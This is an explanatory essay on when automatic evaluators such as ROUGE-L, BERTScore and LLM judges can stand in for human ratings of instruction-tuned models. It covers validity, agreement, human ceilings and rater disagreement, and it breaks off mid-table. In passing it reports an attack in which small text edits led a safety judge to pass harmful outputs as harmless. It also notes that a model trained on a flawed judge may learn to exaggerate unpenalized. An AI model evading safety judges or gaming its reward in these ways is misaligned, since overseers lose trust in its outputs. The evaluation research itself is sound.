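# When automatic evaluation can stand in for human evaluation of instruction-tuned language models, and how to check

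## How people and machines score instruction-tuned models

An instruction-tuned language model is a language model trained further to carry out requests in ordinary language, such as a request to translate a sentence or draft a letter. To compare versions of a model, developers need scores for their answers. Human ratings are the usual standard, but they take time and money, so developers often use automatic evaluators, which score answers without a person. Some measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, which is known or agreed to be good. Others, called LLM judges, are large language models (LLMs) that a developer prompts to grade the answer.

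### Instruction tuning and open-ended answers

Language models first learn to predict the next word of text from the web. A model with only this training continues a text and may not do what the text asks. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) proposed instruction tuning as a remedy in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They trained a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on more than 60 existing datasets, which they rephrased as instructions using ten templates per dataset. Labelled film reviews, for example, became requests to say whether a review is positive or negative. On types of task left out of this training, the model beat the larger, untuned GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023) explain in *Large Language Model Instruction Following* that a model trained on labelled examples of one task can handle only new cases of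 that task, whereas training on many written instructions can carry over to tasks that were not in the training.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer, and used its predictions in place of human ratings as the reward in further training. Raters preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters.

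Some requests, such as labeling a review positive or negative, have one right answer that a program can check. Most requests from OpenAI's customers had no single right answer. Ouyang and colleagues put open-ended generation and brainstorming at about 57% of use, and classification and question answering at about 18%. One of their sample prompts is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. Nobody can list all the acceptable stories in advance, and two good ones may share almost no phrases.

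Good results on checkable tasks did not carry over to such requests either. When Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on Wei and colleagues' task collection, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the tuned model's 78% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that one reason is that researchers build public datasets around tasks that are easy to score automatically.

### Ratings by people

The simplest human rating is a grade on an ordinal scale, where the order of the grades is meaningful but the distance between them may not be. OpenAI's contractors graded overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about each output, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) of Linköping University used a scale from 1 to 3 in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* and asked for separate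 grades for naturalness, relatedness to the prompt and correctness.

In pairwise preference, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Ranking yields many comparisons at once, since a rater who ranks nine answers has in effect made 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 comparisons.

Raters disagree, so a study with several ratings per answer needs a rule for combining them. Doostmohammadi and colleagues took a majority vote among three raters to limit the influence of a single outlying rating. Grades of 3, 3 and 1 became a 3, where an average would have given 2.33, and three different grades became a neutral 2. At least two raters gave the same correctness grade to 93.5% of the answers. Agreement rates depend heavily on the scale and the task. OpenAI's contractors, who chose between outputs on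 a much wider range of requests, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

Human evaluation takes organisation. OpenAI screened and hired about 40 contractors, trained them, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with one follow-up each, and collected about 3,000 votes. They also opened Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It drew about 30,000 votes in a month, but visitors chose the questions.

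The Linköping group's budget covered only 20 of the 119 English tasks in their test collection, with 15 examples from each. Twelve combinations of model, training data and test language still produced 3,600 answers for people to read. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, graded the whole set in 15 to 20 minutes for about 100 US dollars. This was not much cheaper than human rating, according to the group, but it saved time, which matters a lot when a developer wants to compare new versions of a model every few days.

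### Automatic evaluators on one example

Suppose two models are asked to sum up a market survey in one short sentence, and the reference answer is "people like foreign cars". One answers "consumers prefer imported cars" and the other "people like visiting places abroad". *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses these three sentences to show where word matching goes wrong.

**ROUGE-L**, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for evaluating summaries, compares an answer with a reference text by finding their longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Recall (R) is the length of the subsequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision (P) is its length divided by the length of the answer. A common form of the score combines them as F = 2PR / (P + R).

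The good answer shares only "cars" with the reference, so its precision and recall are both 1/4 and its score is 0.25. The bad answer is wrong but shares "people like", so its recall is 2/4, its precision is 2/5, and its score is higher, at about 0.44.

Short labels can produce misleading scores in the same way. In one task that Doostmohammadi and colleagues used, the permitted answers include "B entails A" and "B contradicts A". A model that picks the wrong one still matches two of the three words and scores about 0.66.

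**BERTScore** replaces exact matching with a comparison of meanings. A neural network called BERT turns every word, or piece of a word, into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and on the sentence around it. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Each word of the reference is paired with the most similar word of the answer, and the average of these similarities is recall:

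R = (1 / number of words in the reference) × Σ (highest similarity to any word in the answer)

Precision is calculated the same way, starting from the words of the answer, and precision and recall combine into F as before. Suppose "people" matches "consumers" at 0.7, "like" matches "prefer" at 0.8, "foreign" matches "imported" at 0.8 and "cars" matches "cars" at 0.9. Recall is then 3.2 / 4 = 0.8, so the good answer now gets credit for its synonyms. In practice even unrelated sentences score well above zero, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. They tested BERTScore on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, whose tasks are very different from answering open-ended requests to a chatbot.

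ROUGE-L and BERTScore compare a model's answer with a reference answer. They don't use the user's request, so they measure whether the answer did what the user asked only indirectly, through the reference.

An **LLM judge** reads the request itself. Zheng and colleagues distinguish three modes of use:

- In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains the request and both answers, and the judge names the better one or declares a tie. Because the verdict can depend on which answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only if both runs agreed. The number of pairs grows quickly: 6 models make 15 pairs, and 20 models make 190.
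- In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number, on MT-Bench from 1 to 10. This scales better, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the numbers may shift when the judge model changes.
- In reference-guided grading, the prompt also includes a reference answer, here "people like foreign cars". For mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues had the judge model first solve the problem by itself and then used its solution as the reference.

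The judge can also write out reasons for its verdict, which a person can read and check.

Many prompts add a rubric, which lists the criteria to grade by and sometimes describes what each point on the scale means. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) treats criteria or a rubric as a typical part of the method, with correctness, relevance, coherence and instruction following as the usual criteria. For the survey example, a rubric might give one point for naming the right product and one for getting the direction of the preference right. Doostmohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same instructions and 1-to-3 scale as their human raters, and asked it to give its reasoning before the grade.

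### How substitution became normal

ROUGE-L entered this field as a practical compromise when Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) wanted one score that they could compute for all 1,616 tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, which span 76 types. To check it, they had crowdworkers compare each model's answers with the reference answers. The human score was the share of answers rated at least as good as the reference. Across several models and baselines, this share rose almost linearly with the average ROUGE-L score, with a Pearson correlation of 0.998, where 1 is perfect.

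That is strong evidence about the averages of those systems on those tasks, but weak evidence about any single answer. Both measures also used the same reference answers as their standard. Wang and colleagues warned that ROUGE-L fails on rewriting and error correction, where a model can score well by copying the input. For example, if a ten-word sentence has one wrong word, returning it unchanged scores 0.9.

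Later papers adopted the metric, and sometimes its justification. *Self-Instruct* (2022) compared models by ROUGE-L on the 119 English test tasks of the same collection, and reported 39.9 for its own model against 40.8 for an early InstructGPT. *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023) scored every task with ROUGE-L and cited the earlier finding that it aligns well with human evaluation. Wang and colleagues had used the same tasks, but with different models.

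In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and 58 human raters judge six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. The paper summarized this as over 80% agreement, on a par with agreement between humans, and this finding became the standard reason for using an LLM to judge chatbots.

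These figures leave out ties. With ties counted, and with GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts treated as ties, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, compared with 33% for random guessing. For one of the two conversation turns, dropping ties cut the number of votes from 1,343 to 859, so the headline figure describes the clearer cases. Agreement also depended on which models were compared, ranging from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for those far apart. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no instruction tuning. The study also combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one overall preference and largely omitted safety. Ties remained difficult for later judges. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 matched human voters fairly well on clear winners but called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries.

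Adoption was nevertheless fast. By June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) was listing MT-Bench scores assigned by GPT-4 next to ratings based on 42,000 human votes.

In 2026, LLM judges are used in multi-agent systems and in training as well as for leaderboards. The clearest count comes from medicine, where *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) sorted 49 articles by how they used the judge. In 37, the judge scored or compared outputs. In 9, it was part of a multi-agent system, where it checked the other agents' work and sent back feedback. In the remaining 3, its scores served as the reward in training. A second review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), reports the use of judges in clinical decision support, clinical text processing, medical question answering and medical education.

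The proportions may well differ outside medicine. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) cites several recent papers on rubrics and learned critics as training signals for open-ended tasks. A judge's mistakes matter more in training, because they can affect the model as well as its reported score.

### Checking the evaluator

A meta-evaluation is a study that evaluates an evaluator. Researchers collect answers from several models, have people rate them, and run the automatic evaluator on the same answers. They then compare the two sets of scores using an agreement rate, a correlation or a chance-corrected statistic such as Cohen's kappa. Wang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues each did this for the evaluator they wanted to use.

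Later meta-evaluations are broader. Doostmohammadi and colleagues compared ROUGE-L, BERTScore and GPT-4 on the same answers in English and Swedish, and found that how well each agreed with human judgments depended strongly on the task. In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models as judges, each with 15 prompting methods, on four human-annotated datasets. The models' ranking stayed largely the same across prompting methods, but results sometimes differed between datasets.

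That last finding matters to developers who choose an evaluator by citing an earlier study, because the study's questions, models and raters are rarely the same as their own. What must a developer show before using a machine score in place of a human one? Can this be shown for an evaluator in general, or only for a given task, criterion, language and use?

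## Validity, reliability and agreement

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. What such a figure is worth depends on three notions that are easy to confuse:

- **Reliability** is the degree to which an evaluator gives the same result when somebody repeats the measurement.
- **Agreement** is how closely two sets of ratings of the same items match, by a stated statistic.
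- **Validity** is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a certain quality, for a stated use. Measurement theorists call that quality the construct. Correctness and helpfulness are examples.

### Cases that pull the three apart

A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still be worthless. If it always picks the answer that comes first in the prompt, it will return the same verdict every time it is run on that prompt, whichever answer is better. In a 2026 audit of 21 judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes found that real judges can also be consistent but biased by position.

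Swapping the order of the answers exposes this judge, but not one that always picks the longer answer. If human raters choose the longer answer in 65 of 100 pairs, a program that only compares word counts will agree with them 65% of the time. The longer answers may have been better because they were more complete, but word count stops tracking quality as soon as a developer trains a model to write at length.

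Low agreement can also be misleading. If raters miss an arithmetic mistake in 10 of 100 answers but grade the rest correctly, a judge that grades all 100 correctly will agree with them on only 90.

Reliability and validity also fail in different ways. Jacobs and Wallach explain in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that a measurement of a person's height is the true height plus an error:

measured height = true height + error

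If errors in measuring height are random and average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height. Averaging doesn't remove the error in heights reported on dating websites, where men overstate theirs more often than women and by more. Similarly, if a judge's grades have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 25 independent gradings has a standard deviation of only 1/√25 = 0.2 points. But if the judge also adds a point to every answer with bullet lists, averaging doesn't remove that point. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) notes that unreliability and invalidity call for different repairs. The idea behind an unreliable measure may be sound and need a better implementation, while an invalid measure may still be a good measure of something else.

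*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of agreement: agreement on the level of the scores, closeness on each paper, and agreement on the order of the papers. If people give three answers 4, 5 and 6 points and a judge gives them 7, 8 and 9, the order matches, but the judge's scores are all 3 points too high. A developer could use this judge to find the best of the three answers, but not to decide which ones meet a threshold of 6.

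### The parts of construct validity

Researchers can't observe a construct such as correctness or socioeconomic status directly, so they infer it from things they can observe. The procedure they use is called its operationalization. Jacobs and Wallach argue that much harm comes from confusing a construct with its operationalization. One of their examples is software that US health care providers use to find the patients who most need extra care. Many of these models predict future costs and treat them as a stand-in for needs. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, so a model could predict costs perfectly and still underestimate the needs of patients with poor access. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black.

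Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The right-hand column below applies each to an LLM judge that grades correctness.

| Aspect | Question | Evidence for a judge of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | A person reads a sample of grades and finds none absurd |
| Content | Does the procedure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | The rubric covers omissions as well as false statements, and ignores politeness |
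| Convergent | Do the scores correlate with validated measures of the same construct? | Grades follow those of experts who checked the facts |
| Discriminant | Do the scores pick up other constructs? | Among equally correct answers, longer ones don't get higher grades |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related things that did not go into them? | Users have to correct highly graded answers less often |
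| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out what is known about the construct? | Grades fall when a model loses access to the document it needs |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | Models chosen by grade don't get worse in ways the grade misses |

Validity in this sense is a matter of degree. Most studies of LLM judges supply convergent evidence, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparison with a measure that nobody has properly validated can give "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend and counts arrests as if they were crimes. Its scores would probably correlate well with those of other programs that do the same. Checking one LLM judge against another carries the same risk.

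### Whether validity belongs to a judge or to its use

There are two main accounts of validity. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues treat it as a property of the instrument, which is valid if differences in the construct cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who worked on educational testing, treat it as a property of how the scores are interpreted and used. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), the professional standards for educational and psychological tests follow the second account. Kane's method is to write down the intended interpretation or use, along with every assumption it needs, and then test those assumptions.

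*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats Borsboom's and Kane's accounts as complementary, since Borsboom's describes what validity is and Kane's describes how to check for it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) objects that Messick and Kane's notion of validity becomes extremely broad, because it mixes the question of what a score measures with the ethical and practical consequences of using it.

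For someone choosing an evaluator, the two accounts mostly lead to the same work. On Kane's account, the claim "GPT-4 is a valid judge" is incomplete without a qualification such as "of the correctness of short English answers, for the purpose of ranking models". On Borsboom's, the claim could be true as it stands, but somebody would still have to show that correctness drives the grades in Swedish as well as in English. The accounts differ on whether consequences bear on validity. If a judge measures correctness well but its adoption puts human raters out of work, Messick would count that job loss in an assessment of validity, while Borsboom's definition excludes it.

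### From agreement to measurement

The usual argument for an LLM judge is short: it agrees with people, so it measures what they measure. Written out in Kane's manner, it needs five premises:

1. The human ratings measure the construct.
2. The judge and the raters answered the same question.
3. The judge's scores match the ratings on the items tested.
4. They match because the judge's scores depend on the construct, and not on something that tends to accompany it.
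5. All this also holds for the answers and the decision the developer has in mind.

An agreement study tests the third premise. The others are often left as assumptions.

Human ratings deserve less trust than they usually get. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) cites a survey of twenty years of human evaluation of generated text, which found that researchers defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all and often gave raters vague instructions. If a study didn't define "fluency", agreement with its fluency ratings doesn't show that an automatic judge measures fluency.

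Judges are also not always given the same question as the human raters. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how three papers used SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings that researchers often use to validate judges. The human raters had seen five summaries side by side and scored each for fluency from 1 to 5, with instructions to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Only one of the three papers gave its judge this definition, and it muddled the definition by labelling the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another paper wrote its own definition and used a scale from 1 to 3, and the third gave no definition.

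### A judge that counted mentions as mistakes

A mismatch between the judge's question and the study's question can reverse a conclusion, as happened in Rodrigues (2026), *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. In the experiment, teams of three language-model agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. An LLM judge checked the agents' messages against the true facts of the trip. Rodrigues defined the hallucination rate over the agents' assertions. In the first version of the study, from June 2026, this rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when all agents could read each other's messages, and Rodrigues concluded that the error was spreading through the team.

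The new version withdraws that conclusion. Suppose an agent reports that the bookings are for Lisbon although the trip is to Barcelona. It mentions a wrong city without adopting it, but a judge told to flag every contradiction counts that as an error. Rodrigues had not saved the original messages, so the re-scoring used 1,832 messages from a later, unpublished round. There a judge had flagged which of six facts each message contradicted, and the share of flagged facts had risen from 0.289 to 0.554 when agents shared their messages. Three judges from three companies now labelled each fact as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, stated correctly or absent. The rate of mentions is the sum of the first two labels, so the effect of sharing messages splits in the same way:

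change in mentions = change in wrong assertions + change in attributions
0.200 = −0.021 + 0.220 (with rounding)

Sharing messages made agents talk about the wrong city more but did not detectably increase wrong assertions (95% confidence interval −0.046 to +0.004). The judges found that the booking agent's teammates attributed the wrong destination to someone else in 49 of 50 messages.

It is still unclear whether errors spread a little. No person has checked the new labels, and the main comparison had only ten trials with shared messages. In 40 new trials per condition with Claude models as judges, wrong assertions fell by 0.051 when two judges had to agree on the label and rose by 0.016 when one judge's label was enough. Mentions rose far more than assertions under either rule.

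A stronger model would not have prevented the original mistake. When Rodrigues counted attributions as errors, the three new judges largely reproduced the rise from the unpublished round. A comparison with human ratings might not have revealed the mistake either, because people following the same instructions would have had to flag the same sentences.

### Whether verdicts change when they should

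Most work on the weaknesses of LLM judges asks whether a verdict survives changes that should not matter, such as a new order or a different layout. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, add the opposite requirement. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct alone, and must change it when an edit alters the construct. They measure two probabilities:

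- invariance S = the probability that the verdict stays the same after an irrelevant edit
- sensitivity R = the probability that the verdict changes after a relevant edit

A judge that gives every answer the same grade has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither value limits the other. Both judges average 0.5, so a single combined score does not distinguish them.

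The construct in the experiment was overclaiming, which is when a scientific sentence goes beyond its evidence. Relevant edits widened a claim's scope (e.g. from one river basin to all basins) or made it more forceful (e.g. by deleting "may"). Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, register or clause order. One language model wrote the edits and a second, from another family, checked them. Three people who did not know which sentence had been edited then decided whether either sentence overclaimed. They confirmed 246 of 288 relevant edits and 96 of 190 irrelevant ones. Seven judges from other model families graded the sentences, which came from four domains.

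Chen and colleagues converted each judge's grades into verdicts, using a cut-off chosen so that at least 90% of irrelevant edits left the verdict unchanged. With these cut-offs, the judges averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319. The high invariance is partly a result of how the cut-offs were chosen, so the main finding is the low sensitivity. On average, the judges missed about two of every three relevant edits. They still responded to the construct, since relevant edits changed the verdict almost six times as often as irrelevant ones (0.319 against 0.055).

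The results for individual judges show that repeatability is a poor guide to sensitivity. Llama 4 Scout repeated its grade 97% of the time but had the lowest sensitivity, 0.093, while Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its grade only 41% of the time and had the highest, 0.561. All the judges caught wider claims more often than more forceful ones (0.383 versus 0.262 on average), though for one judge the difference was close to zero. They were worst at spotting deleted hedges (0.210).

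The study covers one construct, in English, and reports no separate results for the four domains. A judge that misses a deleted "may" could still be good at spotting a false date or an unhelpful reply. The seven models come from their makers' smaller or cheaper lines, so stronger judges may do better. The two edits that add length were meant to be irrelevant, but the annotators could not agree that they were, so the study dropped them. The invariance figure therefore leaves out length bias, the best-known bias of LLM judges. Chen and colleagues also state in the abstract that the two kinds of overclaiming respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but their experiment did not measure this. They regard 0.319 as a lower bound, since some edits may not have changed the correct verdict, but their formula counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction.

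The same paper asks why agreement studies had not turned up the problem, and tests the labels that researchers use to validate judges. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters, and never the question. They applied them to five public datasets. In the four that consist of pairs of answers, the classifiers picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%:

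| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preferred answer picked from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | construction of the pair | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | construction of the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | construction of the pair | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | human votes | 67.4% |

RewardBench shows how hard it is to stop length from predicting the preferred answer. Its design keeps preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones, but now always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

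The MT-Bench result bears directly on the best-known evidence for LLM judges. People agreed with one another on 81% of the benchmark's clear cases, so a classifier that scores 67% without seeing the question gets more than halfway from guessing to human agreement. This comparison is rough because the two figures may rest on different selections of votes. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people is well above 67%, so surface features alone don't explain it. But they could account for much of it, and the 85% figure doesn't show how much. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting the gap between human agreement and the best surface classifier's score, which is the range available for showing that a judge does more than respond to surface features.

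These percentages don't show that the human votes are wrong. Thorough answers tend to be long, and the classifiers also saw a little content, because strings of up to five characters include many whole words. Chen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people simply prefer longer answers.

The last premise, that a result carries over to new answers and a new decision, is the one developers most often take from someone else's study. It can fail when the use changes, even if the task stays the same. For example, a judge that cannot distinguish careful claims from exaggerated ones will make a leaderboard slightly inaccurate, but a model trained on that judge's scores can learn that exaggeration does not lower its score.

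### What researchers check in practice

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, show how much of this argument researchers test in a field with a long tradition of measurement. They reviewed 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept, in 50 tasks. Most of the tasks involved labelling texts, such as marking posts as offensive, rather than grading other models' answers, but the problem of validation is the same.

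For 39 of the 50 tasks, researchers gave convergent evidence by comparing the model's output with another measure of the same concept. Eight tasks had no reported validation, and 28 of the other 42 relied on a single aspect of validity. For 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it.

The comparisons were often weak. Some papers did not report how well their human coders agreed, and others reported low or moderate agreement. One paper checked 50 posts out of 68,000. In eight tasks the standard of comparison was an off-the-shelf program, such as one that counts emotional words, and in six of those nobody had checked that the program worked on that task. Desai and colleagues warn that relying on convergence alone can carry old measurement mistakes into new systems.

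### The case against LLM judges, and a reply

Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) call the enthusiasm for LLM judges premature. They examine four assumptions behind it: that LLM judges can stand in for human judgment, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap.

The criticism of human ratings described above challenges the first assumption. Against the second, the paper cites evidence that judges apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Their explanations look convincing, which is face validity, but few studies check whether the explanations reflect how the judge reached its verdict. Judges that screen for harmful content can fail badly under attack. In one study, small changes to the text led a safety judge to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. On scale, the paper points out that developers now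 use related models to generate training data, to train on it and to grade the result, and that judges tend to favour models from their own family. On cost, it includes the energy that large models use and the income that crowdworkers lose.

These objections differ in strength. The one about human ratings challenges the basis of nearly every agreement study. The attack results matter a lot for a safety filter, which people will try to fool, but less for comparing ordinary answers. Energy use and lost income are real problems, but they count against validity only under Messick's broad definition. The paper also collects examples of failure without estimating how common failure is.

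The best reply starts from the view that validity must be established separately for each use. A judge's performance on hate speech is weak evidence of how well it grades short factual answers, and vice versa. If human ratings of fluency are ill-defined, returning to human raters won't help until someone defines fluency. A developer can still make a sound case for one use by defining the construct, checking the human ratings, giving the judge and raters the same question, and testing whether verdicts change when they should.

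The critics Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) have also moved in this direction with *LLJ Cards*, which offers 45 questions for anyone who sets up an LLM judge. Some of the questions are about the context of use, how the criteria were selected, what the criteria miss and what harm incorrect results could do. They note that a summarizer for hospital records needs different criteria from one for book reviews. They also say that correlation with a reference metric captures only one aspect of validity.

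The remaining dispute is mostly about how much evidence is enough. Validating an LLM judge again for every task, criterion and language uses up part of the savings from using one, and requires human ratings good enough to serve as the standard.

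## Human ratings as the standard

People who rate the same answers often disagree, so a judge's agreement with people needs to be compared with people's agreement with one another. This inter-rater agreement varies widely between tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people graded 300 answers, and the average correlation between two people's grades was 0.967. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated the fluency of 140 speech samples from language learners, and the expected correlation between two raters was only 0.371. A judge whose grades correlate at 0.6 with human grades would be poor by the standard of the first study but may be as good as a judge can get by that of the second.

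### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is the agreement that one human rater reaches with the other raters on the same items. Researchers usually estimate it by holding out one rater, comparing that rater's grades with the mean or median of the rest, and repeating this for every rater. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) applies this method to the three experts who graded the 1,600 summaries in SummEval. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The ceiling was 0.749 for consistency (whether a summary sticks to the facts of its source) and 0.416 for relevance. A judge that scores 0.42 on both criteria therefore agrees with the experts about as well as another expert does on relevance, but much less well on consistency.

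"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word, because a judge can rise above it. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) separates two limits: the score of a typical rater, who has personal quirks and makes slips, and the score of an ideal model that predicts the true average opinion without any such noise. How far apart they lie depends on the number of raters behind the reference. Suppose each rating is a true value plus an independent error, and r is the correlation between two raters. Then:

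- reliability of the mean of k raters: R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)
- expected correlation of a typical rater with the mean of k others: √(r × R)
- expected correlation of an error-free judge with that mean: √R

With r = 0.371, as in the fluency ratings, this gives:

| Reference | Typical rater | Error-free judge |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Mean of 3 raters | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Mean of 80 raters | 0.60 | 0.99 |

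So a correlation of 0.6 could come from a perfect judge measured against one person, or from an ordinary person measured against 80. (The speaking study also measured the latter figure directly and got 0.62.)

The choice of reference alone can also make a judge look better than people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges and three people per item grade answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On one rubric, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.418 with individual raters' scores and 0.519 with the mean of all three raters. The correlation between two raters was 0.474. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 unfairly favors the judges, because the mean of three raters is an easier target than a single rater. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by holding out one rater and scoring both that rater and the judge against the mean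 of the other two. Statistical tests of whether a judge can replace a human rater build on a similar comparison.

As a further precaution, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups, one to estimate the ceiling and one to test the classifier. If the classifier then beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper's rule is to suspect a bad estimate or leaked test labels rather than claim superhuman performance.

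When agreement between human raters is low, an automatic judge can match it without being reliable. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a benchmark of whether models give in when users challenge them, two people agreed with a kappa of 0.395, and the judge agreed with people at 0.405 to 0.469. The paper attributes most of the error to ambiguous cases near the boundary between labels. That may be right, but the comparison rests on only 30 items.

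### What an average can hide

When two raters give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a coin flip always agrees with one of them, which is more agreement than they had with each other. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) use a simulation of this kind to show that even a random labeller can appear to perform well if people disagree often enough. They recommend reporting results separately for items where people agree and items where they don't.

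They tried this on MNLI, a dataset in which five people say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the overall figures looked excellent:

| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha, judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
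| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The human figure is 1.00 because Elangovan and colleagues selected only items that all five people had labelled alike. A sixth person would probably have missed a few of them too. The more informative figure is the 11% of these items that the judge labelled differently. A developer can check whether the judge makes plain mistakes by reading those items.

The same problem turns up in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge to classify how models respond to users who disagree with them. With four labels for what happened to the model's claim, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a human and 0.54 between two humans. The paper took this as a sign that the distinction is difficult. But when both humans chose the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the four labels were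 reduced to two, for whether the model kept or dropped its claim.

### Why people disagree

Some disagreement is noise, such as a tired rater's slip, and averages out over more raters.

Other disagreement is stable: two people who differ about whether a text is readable may well differ in the same way next week, and the average of a 1 and a 5 represents neither opinion. For such cases, Elangovan and colleagues suggest comparing whole distributions. They group the items by median human rating and measure how much the distribution of the judge's ratings differs from that of the human ratings in each group. When Mistral Large judged the coherence of summaries, this comparison revealed a problem that its alpha of 0.49 did not. The model almost never gave a 5, although the median human rating was 5 for over 24% of the summaries.

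Disagreement can also arise when a single rater finds more than one answer defensible. The instructions may not define "toxic" precisely enough to decide whether a sarcastic remark qualifies, or the rater may lack the context needed to judge it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks force a single choice, so the data don't record that the rater found other answers defensible.

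This can change which judge looks best. Take 100 answers and a developer who wants to block everything that could reasonably count as toxic. Raters and two judges first choose one label each, and then mark every label they consider defensible:

| Answers | People: one label / all defensible | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clearly toxic | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 50 clearly harmless | no / no | no / no | no / no |
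| 30 borderline | no / yes and no | no / no | yes / yes and no |

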